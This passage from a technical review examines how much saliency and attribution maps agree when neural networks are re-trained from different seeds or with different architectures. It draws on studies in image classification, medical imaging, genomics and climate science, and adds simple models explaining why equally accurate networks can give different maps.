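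Woerl and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting weights by training a set of ResNet18 networks from the same starting weights and varying only the other random choices. The gradient ratio was 0.83, compared with 0.69 when the starting weights also varied. These ratios correspond to similarities between two maps of about 0.41 and 0.33. Networks that start out identical therefore still end up with largely different gradient maps if they see the photographs in a different order. The difference between the two ratios is also not much larger than the unexplained difference between 0.69 and the 0.59 that the main experiment gave for the same kind of network on the same dataset.

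Apicella and colleagues focused on this comparison in a study they have submitted to a journal for peer review. They used three tables (the spoken letters, 5,620 handwritten digits reduced to 64 numbers each, and 5,000 artificial waveforms with 21 inputs) and two image sets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the tables, and ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on the images. Within each pool of 100 networks, they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three at once. They repeated everything with four batch sizes and computed maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP.

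On the tables, networks with different starting weights generally had the least overlap in their top-ranked inputs. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more. When everything varied, agreement was about as low as with different starting weights alone, which suggests that the starting weights cause most of the disagreement. This pattern broadly held for all four attribution methods and for every cut-off from the top 5% to the top 25% of inputs.

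Among networks that met the accuracy tolerance, those trained from different starting weights still had the least similar maps, so differences in accuracy probably don't fully explain the dissimilarity. Different starting weights also produced the widest spread of accuracy. On the spoken letters, the standard deviation was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, against 0.8 to 1.2 for data order or dropout. The tolerance left fewer networks in the starting-weights pool than in the others.

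Another weakness of the experiment is that the networks in the data-order and dropout pools all started from the same weights, which may not be typical. On the waveforms, these pools averaged 83.2% to 83.9% accuracy, whereas the pools with varied starting weights averaged 84.0% to 84.5%, so the shared weights were probably slightly worse than average. Repeating the experiment with several sets of starting weights would show whether the effect of data order depends on them.

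On the images, the sources of randomness differed much less in their effects. This fits the modest effect that Woerl and colleagues found when they fixed the starting weights of an image classifier. One possible reason is that convolutional networks learn similar edge and texture detectors from almost any start. Another is that maps with thousands of inputs are more likely to agree by chance. Apicella and colleagues mention both but point out that their experiment can't distinguish between them, because they used one architecture for all the tables and another for all the images. The results therefore don't show whether the architecture, the type of data or the number of inputs caused the difference between images and tables.

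Loosening the accuracy tolerance hardly changed the agreement between image maps, so scientists won't get more consistent maps by keeping only the most accurate networks. Part of this result follows from how little the networks differed in accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, so 100 networks would typically span about 1 to 1.5 points. The tolerances went up to 3 points, and those in the upper half of that range admitted few or no further networks.

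Even networks of similar accuracy often disagreed about individual images. On CIFAR-10, for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in the accepted set predicted different classes. The map comparisons leave out the pairs that disagree.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, re-trained networks with either a new seed or one training example removed, and compared their gradients. On a tabular dataset of German loan applicants, models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important inputs. If a bank told a rejected applicant which five inputs mattered most, re-training the model would probably change at least three of them.

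### Averaging over networks

One way to reduce the noise in single maps is to train many networks and average their maps. Woerl and colleagues found that the average gradient map stabilizes after a fairly small number of networks. Using the standard rule that random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, they calculate that averaging maps from 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold and averaging maps from 50 raises it sevenfold. They conclude that this brings the ratio well above 1 for every method.

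This is convincing for the gradient, where 0.59 becomes about 3.2, but less so for SHAP, whose lowest ratio, 0.25 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, becomes about 1.4. Multiplying the floor of about 0.18 for thirty unrelated maps by the same factor of 5.5 gives about 1, so a result only slightly above 1 is weak evidence that the average contains a signal.

Woerl and colleagues also tested averaging by searching for the image that would most strongly activate a given class, first in one ResNet18 and then in 20 of them together. The images from the 20 networks were often cleaner and seemed to show more complete features of the class. This is an informal visual judgement, but it suggests that each network relies on only some of the features that identify a class, so a map from a single network would be incomplete rather than false.

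On tables, Black and colleagues report that replacing single models with simple ensembles doubled the agreement between attributions on key metrics, on average across their experiments. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing an averaged map together with either its standard deviation or how often each input ranks among the top, because an average alone can hide strong disagreement. For example, if half the networks rely on the North Pacific and half on the tropics, the average map will show both regions, although no single network uses both.

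Woerl and colleagues note that averaging over seeds also does not remove other influences, such as the architecture and the training settings. They did not average over architectures because it is unclear which ones a fair average should include.

### Ten seeds and one set of features

The experiment with AI-generated images found far higher agreement between seeds. Its models predicted how authentic people find an image, measured as the average rating of 25 participants on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers started from six networks already trained on large image collections: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, which is a ResNet50 trained without labels. They froze the weights of these networks and trained a small new network on top of each to turn its features into a rating. They did this ten times per architecture, each time with new starting weights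 for the small network and a new split between training and validation images.

They then compared the ten models' maps for each of 138 test images. With Grad-CAM, the average correlation between maps was 0.99 for four of the architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. With LIME, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, with most near 0.85.

These figures describe the stability of the small network on top, as the researchers themselves point out. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of feature maps, and ten models that share a frozen network have exactly the same feature maps for a given image. Only the weights $\alpha_k$ can differ. To see how much this can matter, suppose there are 100 feature maps, each made up of one pattern common to all of them and an equally strong pattern of its own. Take two sets of random positive weights, with a standard deviation equal to their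 mean. The two resulting maps will correlate at about

$$\frac{100^2+100}{100^2+2\cdot 100}\approx 0.99,$$

even though the two sets of weights are unrelated.

A correlation of 0.99 is not guaranteed, because real weights can be negative and agreement could then be much lower. But the maps could agree closely without the models having learned the same thing about authenticity. Maps computed with an untrained network on top of the frozen one would give the right baseline, but the researchers did not run this kind of check.

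The selection of feature maps may have raised the agreement further. Before computing the attribution maps, the researchers removed feature maps one at a time for as long as this reduced the error on the test images. They therefore selected the feature maps of all ten models to fit the same ratings of the same 138 images. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), which compares networks trained on different parts of a dataset, warns that two models may agree trivially on an image that both were trained on, so it requires that at least one of them was not trained on it. Selecting feature maps on shared test images is a milder form of the same problem.

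High stability also did not mean that a model had learned about authenticity. People's ratings of authenticity and general image quality correlated at 0.84, so a model could do well by judging quality alone. To check this, the researchers removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality can predict. The remainder still correlated weakly with the predictions of four architectures (0.15 to 0.24), but hardly at all with those of VGG16 and VGG19 (0.01 and 0.03), whose maps were among the most stable in the experiment.

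### Agreement between architectures

The researchers compared architectures with Grad-CAM and LIME by averaging each architecture's ten maps for an image and correlating the averages. With Grad-CAM, the correlations were low to moderate and far below those between seeds. LIME also gave relatively low correlations. The lowest correlations came from a method that slides blank squares of three sizes over the image and records the change in the predicted rating. The researchers applied this method to only one model per architecture. The average correlation between its maps was near zero for almost every pair of architectures, but 0.35 for the two VGG networks.

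The near-zero result is hard to interpret because the researchers did not measure how well this method's maps agree across seeds. They skipped that comparison because masking every position in one image for all 60 models took about two hours. Fine detail in the maps may account for some of the disagreement. The Grad-CAM result is firmer because Grad-CAM maps agreed closely between seeds. It also shows the limits of averaging, since each Grad-CAM map compared was already an average over ten models.

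The researchers conclude from this that such models do not give "identifiable explanations" of human judgements. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. Here the data are people's ratings, and the unknown is which parts of an image led to them. If several models predict the ratings about equally well but their maps mark different parts, the ratings cannot be used to choose between the maps. The researchers therefore treat a successful model's maps as weak evidence about how people make the judgement.

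The argument is sound if the models predict equally well, but these did not. Their average error ranged from 7.1 points for Barlow Twins to 9.9 for ResNet152, and their correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Noise in the ratings would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of about 0.82. Some of the disagreement between maps could come from the weaker models. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 had similar correlations (0.62 and 0.63), and pairs like this are the best test of the claim.

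Overall accuracy could not single out one explanation, but the check on image quality, which used the same participants' ratings, ruled out the VGG networks as models of authenticity. More detailed behavioural data can therefore eliminate some candidates. Different maps can also be compatible, because people may use several cues and each architecture may pick up only some of them. Averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, which fits this idea, although averaging would also help if it only cancelled the models' separate errors.

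### Why the results differ

| | Woerl and colleagues | Apicella and colleagues | Image-authenticity experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify photographs and clothing | Classify table rows and small images | Predict human ratings of AI-generated images |
| Weights that training changed | All | All | Only those of a small network on top |
| Methods | Gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME and others | Gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LRP | Grad-CAM, LIME, masking |
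| Measure | Signal-to-noise ratio | Overlap of top-ranked inputs | Pixel correlation, Jaccard similarity |
| Agreement between seeds | Low, except for top-layer Grad-CAM | On tables, lowest with new starting weights | High |
| Agreement between architectures | Not measured | Not measured | Low to moderate, near zero for masking |

Resolution and method explain part of the gap between the first and last columns. Woerl and colleagues found high agreement for top-layer Grad-CAM on Imagenette and low agreement for gradients on the same networks, so one study's 0.99 for Grad-CAM maps and another's 0.26 for gradients do not directly conflict. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reduces attribution maps to scores for larger regions and correlates these scores between models. The correlations changed little when the models were re-trained from other seeds, even though, as the paper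 notes, individual maps vary. A claim about broad regions across many images can therefore be much more stable than a claim about where the evidence lies in one image.

LIME allows a closer comparison because both studies used it to score patches rather than pixels. The similarity was about 0.50 when all the weights were re-trained and about 0.85 when only the small network on top was re-trained. The most likely reason for this gap is that the models in the second case shared frozen features, but it could also come from the different measures, a cosine similarity in one study and a correlation in the other, or from differences in LIME's sampling noise.

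Measured agreement also depends on the choice of metric and the tuning of settings, as Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, which compared explanations across several datasets, models and attribution methods. In the authenticity experiment, DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.78, but the Jaccard similarity of their brightest 5% of pixels was 0.41, which means that two maps shared about 58% of those pixels. This is still far above chance, so the choice of metric alone cannot explain why the studies disagree. Apicella and colleagues graph their overlaps without stating the values, so their results are more useful for comparing sources of randomness than for comparing studies.

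The effect of the task remains untested. Predicting a rating may leave a model more or less freedom than separating ten classes. In the authenticity experiment, the training images changed between seeds, but this cannot explain the high agreement because it should have made the maps less alike.

The low agreement between architectures could reflect the architectures themselves or the separate training of their features. Models of the same architecture shared all their features, while models of different architectures used features from separate training runs. Training a second ResNet152 from scratch with another seed, and comparing its maps with the first one's, would help to separate these explanations. The LIME figures from Woerl and colleagues suggest that the two ResNet152s would agree less well than models with frozen features do. Until someone runs that comparison, a scientist who trains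 a whole network from scratch should expect agreement closer to the LIME figures than to the 0.99.

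## Agreement between re-trained models on medical and scientific data

Medical data should produce more stable maps than ordinary photographs do. The lungs are always in roughly the same place on a chest X-ray, and software can align every brain scan to one template. Many medical imaging networks also start from weights trained on photographs, so re-trained copies begin from almost the same point. But some medical training sets contain only a few hundred images, which could make the maps less stable. Published results range from optic nerve maps that barely agree to brain regions whose average relevance hardly changes over 20 training runs.

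### Chest X-rays

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested whether a simple classifier could tell which of two networks a map came from. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) on a collection of 77,483 X-rays. They repeated the training with other seeds, and for some comparisons with the images in another order, and computed SHAP and integrated gradients maps. For each pair of networks $a$ and $b$, they then trained a logistic regression to identify the source of each map. Their consistency score is

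$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\big|,$$

where $M_{(a,b)}$ is the share of maps that the classifier assigns to the right network and $\alpha$ is the number of pairs. A classifier that can only guess is right half the time, which gives a consistency of 1. One that is always right gives 0.

| Model | Data | Method | Consistency | Classifier accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
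| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 83% |
| Three DenseNet-121s combined | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 | 83% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 92% |
| Five kinds of single network | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 0 to 0.07 | 97% to 100% |
| Ten ResNets combined | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 0.22 | 89% |
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 53% |

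The abstract compares the 33% for neural networks with 94% for "kernel methods", meaning support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. These two figures come from different data, but the gap is even wider on the handwritten digits, where the comparison is fair. Like the simplest linear networks of Woerl and colleagues, a support vector machine has a single best solution, so a new seed should hardly change the result. The high score therefore doesn't show that it would find the true signs of oedema, and Watson and colleagues did not train one on X-rays.

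The consistency score measures how hard it is for a classifier to tell two networks' maps apart, so a consistency of 33% does not mean that a third of the map is stable. Suppose network $b$ always produces the same map as network $a$, except for a tiny extra score on one corner pixel. The classifier can learn to check that pixel, so the consistency is 0 even though the maps correlate almost perfectly. If instead two networks' maps are unrelated for every image but have the same overall statistics, the classifier can only guess, and the consistency is 1. Watson and colleagues wanted a score that would detect small changes, and this one does, but it is a poor guide to whether two radiologists looking at the two maps would see the same thing.

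Some of the disagreement could also come from SHAP's sampling. The team's comparison of a network with itself does not rule this out, because the distance was exactly zero, which suggests that they reused one set of SHAP scores instead of running SHAP twice. Sampling is probably not the main cause, though, because integrated gradients can run without random sampling and its consistency was even lower. The team also found that the maps of three X-rays differed in the lungs and heart and in the empty background, and suggested that each network had picked up its own spurious correlations there. That may be right, but a noisy attribution method would also produce differences in the background.

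Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured the similarity of the maps directly with SSIM. They used two public sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, 10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863 images). On each set they trained two copies of InceptionV3 and one DenseNet-121. They then compared the maps from eight attribution methods between the two copies and between the two architectures.

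| | Pneumothorax, same architecture | Pneumothorax, different architectures | Pneumonia, same architecture | Pneumonia, different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most stable method | 0.64 (XRAI) | 0.49 (XRAI) | 0.84 (XRAI) | 0.75 (XRAI) |
| Least stable method | 0.18 (SmoothGrad) | 0.17 (gradient) | 0.27 (SmoothGrad) | 0.18 (SmoothGrad) |

For comparison, they trained networks to mark the abnormality itself, using outlines or boxes that doctors had drawn. The maps from two such networks had an SSIM of 0.98 on pneumothorax and 0.80 on pneumonia. We probably shouldn't expect attribution maps to agree this closely, because the doctors' markings give these networks a common target, whereas two classifiers share only a yes-or-no label for each image. A pneumothorax is also small, so most of an outline map is blank, which raises SSIM.

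Arun and colleagues set their lower benchmark at 0.5 only because it is the midpoint of the scale. The similarity between maps of different X-rays would have been a better benchmark. They calculated this from 50 random pairs, but used it in another test, in which they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. XRAI did badly in that test because its map from the fully randomised network was still more similar to the original map than maps of two different X-rays usually are. XRAI cuts the image into segments before scoring them, and the segments depend only on the image, so every network gets the same ones. At least some of XRAI's stability must therefore come from the image and not from anything the networks learned.

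The team averaged all the doctors' boxes for pneumonia into one fixed map, which was perfectly stable across re-trainings because it used no network. On new X-rays, this map matched the doctors' boxes better than seven of the eight attribution methods did.

Changing the architecture usually lowered agreement further. It did so for all eight methods on the pneumonia images and for five on the pneumothorax images. On pneumothorax, it raised agreement for SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients. This increase may mean little, because each comparison uses a single pair of networks, and one unusual training run could have produced it.

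### Small and large training sets

In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained twenty networks to recognise glaucoma from photographs of the optic nerve. They kept 148 of their 739 photographs for testing and divided the other 591 into five parts. For each of four architectures, they trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time. Any two networks of the same architecture therefore shared three quarters of their training images.

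The team compared maps by region, using the six sectors into which eye doctors divide the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and counting the background as a seventh. For each map, they kept only the pixels that scored at least 75% of the maximum and recorded the share that fell in each region. They then computed the rank correlation between two networks from 1,036 shares per network, seven for each test image.

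For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlations between networks of the same architecture were mostly between 0 and 0.25. They were higher for ResNet50 and Xception, with some pairs above 0.5. Correlations between architectures averaged about 0.125, and some were negative. Correlations between trained and untrained networks ranged from about -0.25 to 0.25. So for VGG19 and InceptionV3, a typical pair of trained networks agreed no better than some pairs in which one network was untrained.

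This agreement is surprisingly low for a comparison of whole regions, since coarse maps usually agree better than fine ones. The 75% threshold may partly explain it. One extreme pixel raises the maximum and can push nearly all the others below the threshold, so the sector scores still depend on a few bright pixels rather than on the sector average.

Sigut and colleagues caution against using these correlations to rank attribution methods, because when several areas of an image contain the same information, networks can use different areas and still perform equally well. A good attribution method should then give different maps for those networks. This applies to glaucoma, which enlarges the hollow at the centre of the optic disc in every direction, so a network could detect it from more than one side. The low correlations then don't show a flaw in the method, but they still make it hard to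 learn from one network's map which part of the nerve matters for diagnosis.

A conference abstract on brain scans, *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, also found low agreement with a small dataset. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds to distinguish 166 people with Alzheimer's disease from 512 healthy people. They treated the networks as ten raters and computed an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters agree and close to 0 when they don't. None of the six attribution methods they tested scored above 0.5. But the networks were only 75% accurate, and labelling everyone healthy would have been 76% accurate, so the results can't show how stable the maps of good networks would be.

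Lack of data can't explain the disagreement in the largest of these experiments. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) used 871,273 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 191,757 patients for training. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks on the same data from different starting weights. Given one patient with the diagnosis and one without, each network on average gave the first a higher score more than 95% of the time.

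For most of the 12 attribution methods, maps from models trained from different starting weights had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65, so the noise in the maps was roughly as strong as the pattern they shared. The average correlation over all the methods varied little between diagnoses, from 0.54 to 0.62.

The methods' correlations ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a version of the gradient, to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Like XRAI, SmoothGrad did not depend entirely on what the network had learned. When Arends and colleagues randomised the weights of a network for atrial fibrillation, the correlation between its old and new maps fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not for SmoothGrad or the plain gradient. Ordinary Grad-CAM was by far the most stable method for photographs in the experiments of Woerl and colleagues, but its correlations varied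 the most here, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so a coarse map does not guarantee agreement.

Training on more data may make attribution maps more stable. The glaucoma and heart results are consistent with this, as are the results of Hwang and colleagues on small and large tables. But the glaucoma and heart studies also differ in their task, methods, measure of agreement and what changed between training runs, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dataset size. A proper test would train networks on nested samples of one dataset and compare the maps at each size.

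More data will probably reduce the disagreement only up to a point. Two networks trained on different small samples may disagree because of chance differences between the samples, and larger samples reduce this effect. But the ten heart networks for each diagnosis all used the same 871,273 recordings and their maps still differed, so the sampling of patients can't explain that disagreement.

### Averages over people and brain regions

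Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used brain scans from 12,314 people with no known mental illness and trained a network 20 times to predict which of ten age and sex groups each person belonged to. Each time, they randomly divided the people into 10,000 for training and 1,157 each for validation and testing. The network was right 58% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

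They made maps with two methods, the gradient and a form of occlusion that hides one part of the brain at a time. For each run, they computed the average relevance of every region in a standard brain atlas. Most regions had a similar share of the relevance in all but a few outlying runs. The team took this as evidence that the network finds consistent representations of the brain.

Abrol and colleagues graph the spread of each region's relevance but give no correlation between runs. They do report a correlation of 0.92 between the average results of the two attribution methods. Region size may account for some of that, because hiding a large region removes more of the brain than hiding a small one. The training sets also overlapped heavily, since two random samples of 10,000 from 12,314 people share about 81% of their members. The networks were trained on samples of 100 to 10,000 people,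 but the maps were compared only at the largest size, so the experiment doesn't show how stability depends on the amount of data.

The biggest difference from the X-ray and heart studies is that they compared averages over many people. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Write the relevance that network $k$ gives to region $r$ for person $p$ as

$$s_{rkp} = g_r + h_{rk} + e_{rkp}.$$

Here $g_r$ is a pattern that all networks share, $h_{rk}$ is network $k$'s own lasting preference for some regions over others, and $e_{rkp}$ is noise that is independent from one person and network to the next. Let $G$, $H$ and $E$ be the variances of these three parts. If each network's map is an average over $n$ people, the correlation between two networks' maps is

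$$\rho_n = \frac{G}{G + H + E/n}.$$

With the invented values $G = 1$, $H = 0.1$ and $E = 9$, the two networks' maps have a correlation of 0.10 for one person and 0.90 when the maps are averaged over 1,157 people. The same two networks could therefore give a radiologist maps of one patient that barely agree and a neuroscientist maps of a population that closely match. Averaging over the thousands of points in a brain region has a similar effect, as long as the noise differs from point to point.

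The results of Abrol and colleagues therefore don't contradict the low agreement in the other studies. They support claims about a population, for example that the insula and the hippocampus carry information about age and sex, but not claims about one patient, for example that the network estimated her age as 70 because of her hippocampus.

Averaging over people doesn't reduce $H$, so the correlation can't exceed $G/(G+H)$ however large $n$ becomes. $H$ was small in the example, but a study of human height suggests that it can be large.

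When a network's input is a DNA sequence, an attribution map gives each letter a score. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) write in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* that these maps often reveal the short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind, and that researchers also use them to estimate the effects of mutations. In a study of height, *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained ten networks on more than half a million genetic variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs, from about 300,000 people. They varied only the seed that shuffles the participants during training. For each variant, they averaged the absolute value of its attribution score over about 33,000 people not used in training.

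Even after averaging over 33,000 people, the ten networks gave noticeably different scores. For the typical variant, the standard deviation across networks was 40% to 50% of the mean with each of four attribution methods. The networks must differ in how heavily they use a variant across the whole population, because the averaging shrinks noise that varies independently from person to person about 180-fold. This is unsurprising in genetics, where people inherit neighbouring variants together and a network can often use one in place of another.

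However, the figure is a median over all variants, and most variants have little or no effect on height. Scores for the few that affect height most could be much more stable, and those are the variants a geneticist would follow up. Adding up the scores over a stretch of DNA might also help, much as Abrol and colleagues combined scores within brain regions, because networks that give the higher score to different neighbouring variants would then get the same total.

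Comparing models by their average scores can hide disagreement entirely. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, trained networks to detect foreign objects, such as buttons and clips, in chest X-rays. They counted a map as correct if its brightest point lay on or close to an object. They trained each of two architectures with three seeds and measured consistency as the difference between the architectures' average scores. For one version of an attribution method called NormGrad, the averages were 0.851 and 0.850, which is almost perfect consistency by this measure.

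If two networks are each right on 85% of the images, they are both right on at least 70%, even if they fail on different images, and that is still good agreement about the brightest point. The networks probably agree because the object is the only evidence in the picture, whereas in glaucoma the evidence is spread around the optic disc. But Grad-CAM scored 0.55 with one architecture and 0.77 with the other on the same X-rays, so even a single, well-defined object doesn't guarantee agreement. A method that missed the object every time would also score as perfectly consistent on this measure.

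Ozer and colleagues ran a similar test on heart scans, where the target was a small structure that shouldn't appear in a correctly aligned image. With one architecture and one version of NormGrad, the average score was 0.43 and the standard deviation across the three seeds was 0.19, so training the network only once could have given a very different score.

### Unfamiliar patterns and climate maps

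A reliable attribution map would be especially valuable to biologists who study how tissue develops, because they often don't know where to look, whereas doctors roughly do for pneumonia or glaucoma. In *A deep learning-based computational pipeline predicts developmental outcome in retinal organoids*, Afting, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) photographed 988 organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from fish stem cells, every half hour for three days. From images taken 11 hours after photography began, their networks could predict fairly accurately whether an organoid would develop pigmented retinal tissue, which experts could not see until about 44 hours.

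The team applied eight attribution methods to three architectures to find out what the networks had detected. They reported that the highlighted patterns were too inconsistent across methods for any biological interpretation. They had no expected pattern to help them choose among the maps. A team that had one might have found a method and an architecture whose map showed it, and published only that map.

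Each cell of a sea-surface temperature map always covers the same place, so climate scientists, unlike the organoid team, can average attribution maps over many months, as the Seattle study did. Averaging reduces noise that differs from month to month but keeps the part that comes from the network itself, the $H$ in the formula above. For example, an average of maps from the El Niño classifier of Toms and colleagues is still a mixture of that network's eight fixed patterns, however many months it includes.

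Estimating $H$ requires several networks, such as the 21 in the year-prediction study of Barnes and colleagues. The team could average each network's maps over the same inputs and correlate the averages. A correlation of 0.9 would mean that the regions that stood out, such as eastern China, depended on the data and the chosen architecture, whereas a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the published map mostly described the one network it came from.

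## Why equally accurate models give different maps, and what averaging changes

Networks with the same training data and architecture can still have lasting differences in which inputs they rely on. We can see why in a model with only two weights.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose two neighbouring cells of an ocean grid always have the same temperature anomaly, so $x_1 = x_2$, and the outcome is $y = 2x_1$. A linear model

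$$f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

predicts perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The weight pairs (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and even (101, −99) all fit every example anyone could collect. The gradient map of each model is simply its pair of weights, so these equally good models have very different maps.

The starting weights determine which pair a training run ends at. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. For the squared error, the two slopes are proportional to the averages of $(f-y)\,x_1$ and $(f-y)\,x_2$ over the training examples, which are equal because the inputs are equal. Every step therefore moves both weights by the same amount, so $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. Of two runs that differ only in their seed, one might start at (0.6, −0.4) and end at (1.5, 0.5), while the other starts at (−0.3, 0.5) and ends at (0.6, 1.4). Cell 1 contributes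 75% of the forecast in the first model and 30% in the second.

A common remedy is a weight penalty, also called weight decay, which adds a small multiple of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ to the error. Among the pairs that sum to 2, (1, 1) has the smallest penalty, so a small penalty brings every run very close to (1, 1), though this may take a long time. If the inputs have a variance of 1 and the added term is $0.001\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, the sum of the weights settles about 2,000 times as fast as their difference shrinks. Stopping training once the predictions are good could therefore leave most of the difference in place.

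With enough training the map is now perfectly stable, but it is wrong if only cell 1 affects the outcome. In that case, warming cell 1 by one degree and leaving cell 2 alone would raise the outcome by 2, but the model would forecast a rise of 1. The penalty, not the ocean, produces the even split. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct it, because the two cells never differ.

Real neighbours differ slightly, so the error does depend on the difference between their weights. If their correlation is 0.99, it depends on the difference 199 times less strongly than on the sum. Gradient descent then takes about 200 times as long to learn the difference as the sum, and noise in the outcome leaves the difference about 14 times as uncertain. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, so with enough data and training, every run would approach the correct weights, (2, 0).

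### Slopes that the data do not fix

In the example, all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Training fixes the model's values on that line, and therefore its slope along the line, but not its slope across it. Photographs and temperature maps also fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. If two networks $f$ and $g$ agree everywhere on the manifold, then

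$$v\cdot\nabla f = v\cdot\nabla g$$

for every direction $v$ that runs along it. In directions that lead off the manifold, the gradients can differ by any amount, and they depend on the architecture, the starting weights and whatever else shaped the run.

Small accidental slopes add up when there are many directions in which real data don't vary. Suppose a map has 4,050 cells, as in the Seattle study, but real data vary in only 50 independent directions. Two networks have the same slopes along those 50 directions, with a combined length of 1, but each has its own random slopes of about 0.03 along the other 4,000. The random slopes in each network then have a combined length of about 1.9, so the two gradient maps have a cosine similarity of only about 0.22, even though the networks make identical predictions on real data. Apart from the map size, these numbers are invented for illustration.

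Other methods have the same problem. To score cell 1, occlusion sets $x_1$ to zero and keeps $x_2$, a combination that never occurs in the data. The model's output for that combination depends on the slope that training did not determine. When both cells are 1 °C above normal, occlusion gives the first model's cells scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and SHAP with a baseline of zero gives the same scores.

A theorem by Black and colleagues goes further for classifiers. Given any classifier with two labels and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$, even one unrelated to the task, there is a second classifier that assigns every input the same label as the first. Its gradient equals the gradient of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the boundary between the labels.

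The proof constructs this classifier by cutting the input space into regions that have one label each. It adds a constant to $g$ in every positive region, large enough to make the result positive, and subtracts a large enough constant in every negative region to make the result negative. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the new classifier has the same gradient as $g$ except in thin strips between regions, where it has to cross zero. For example, let $h(x) = x$ for inputs between −1 and 1, and let $g(x) = -x$. The new classifier is $2 - x$ for positive inputs and $-2 - x$ for negative ones, except for a steep rise around zero. It assigns the same labels as $h$, but its slope outside that rise is −1 instead of +1.

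The theorem applies only to networks that predict labels. A network that forecasts a number must get the values right, which fixes its slopes along the manifold. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

Black and colleagues addressed that second point by re-training networks. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks with different random seeds and another 500 that each left out one training example. As a control, they compared the maps of different test cases within one network.

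| Table | Shared top five, different seeds | Shared top five, one example removed | Control: different cases, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Seizures | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin dosing | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese credit | 76% | 91% | 55% |
| Adult income | 83% | 89% | 46% |

The control column applies to the networks trained with different seeds. On the German credit data, two networks' maps of the same applicant agreed hardly more than one network's maps of two different applicants. Leaving out one of the 800 training examples changed about half of the top five features. The seizure networks were almost 98% accurate, but their maps agreed across seeds no better than the control. The maps agreed much better on the other three datasets, so the theorem's arbitrary gradients are an extreme case.

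### Correlated cells on an ocean grid

The two-input example implies that stronger correlation should make maps vary more between runs and that more data should reduce the variation. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, using artificial sea-surface temperature maps with 460 ocean cells. They took the correlations between cells from real observations and strengthened them in steps to give nine levels. The outcome was again a sum of one nonlinear term per cell, so they knew every cell's true contribution. They trained ten networks from different starting weights for each combination of correlation level and training-set size (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million examples), 360 networks in all.

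Stronger correlation did not lower the average match between the maps and the true contributions. With 1,000 examples, the average match improved at first, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier. But the match also varied more from map to map, especially from the sixth level of correlation on. Some maps matched the true contributions closely, but more maps than before matched them badly. With a million examples, the maps were close to the true contributions at every level of correlation.

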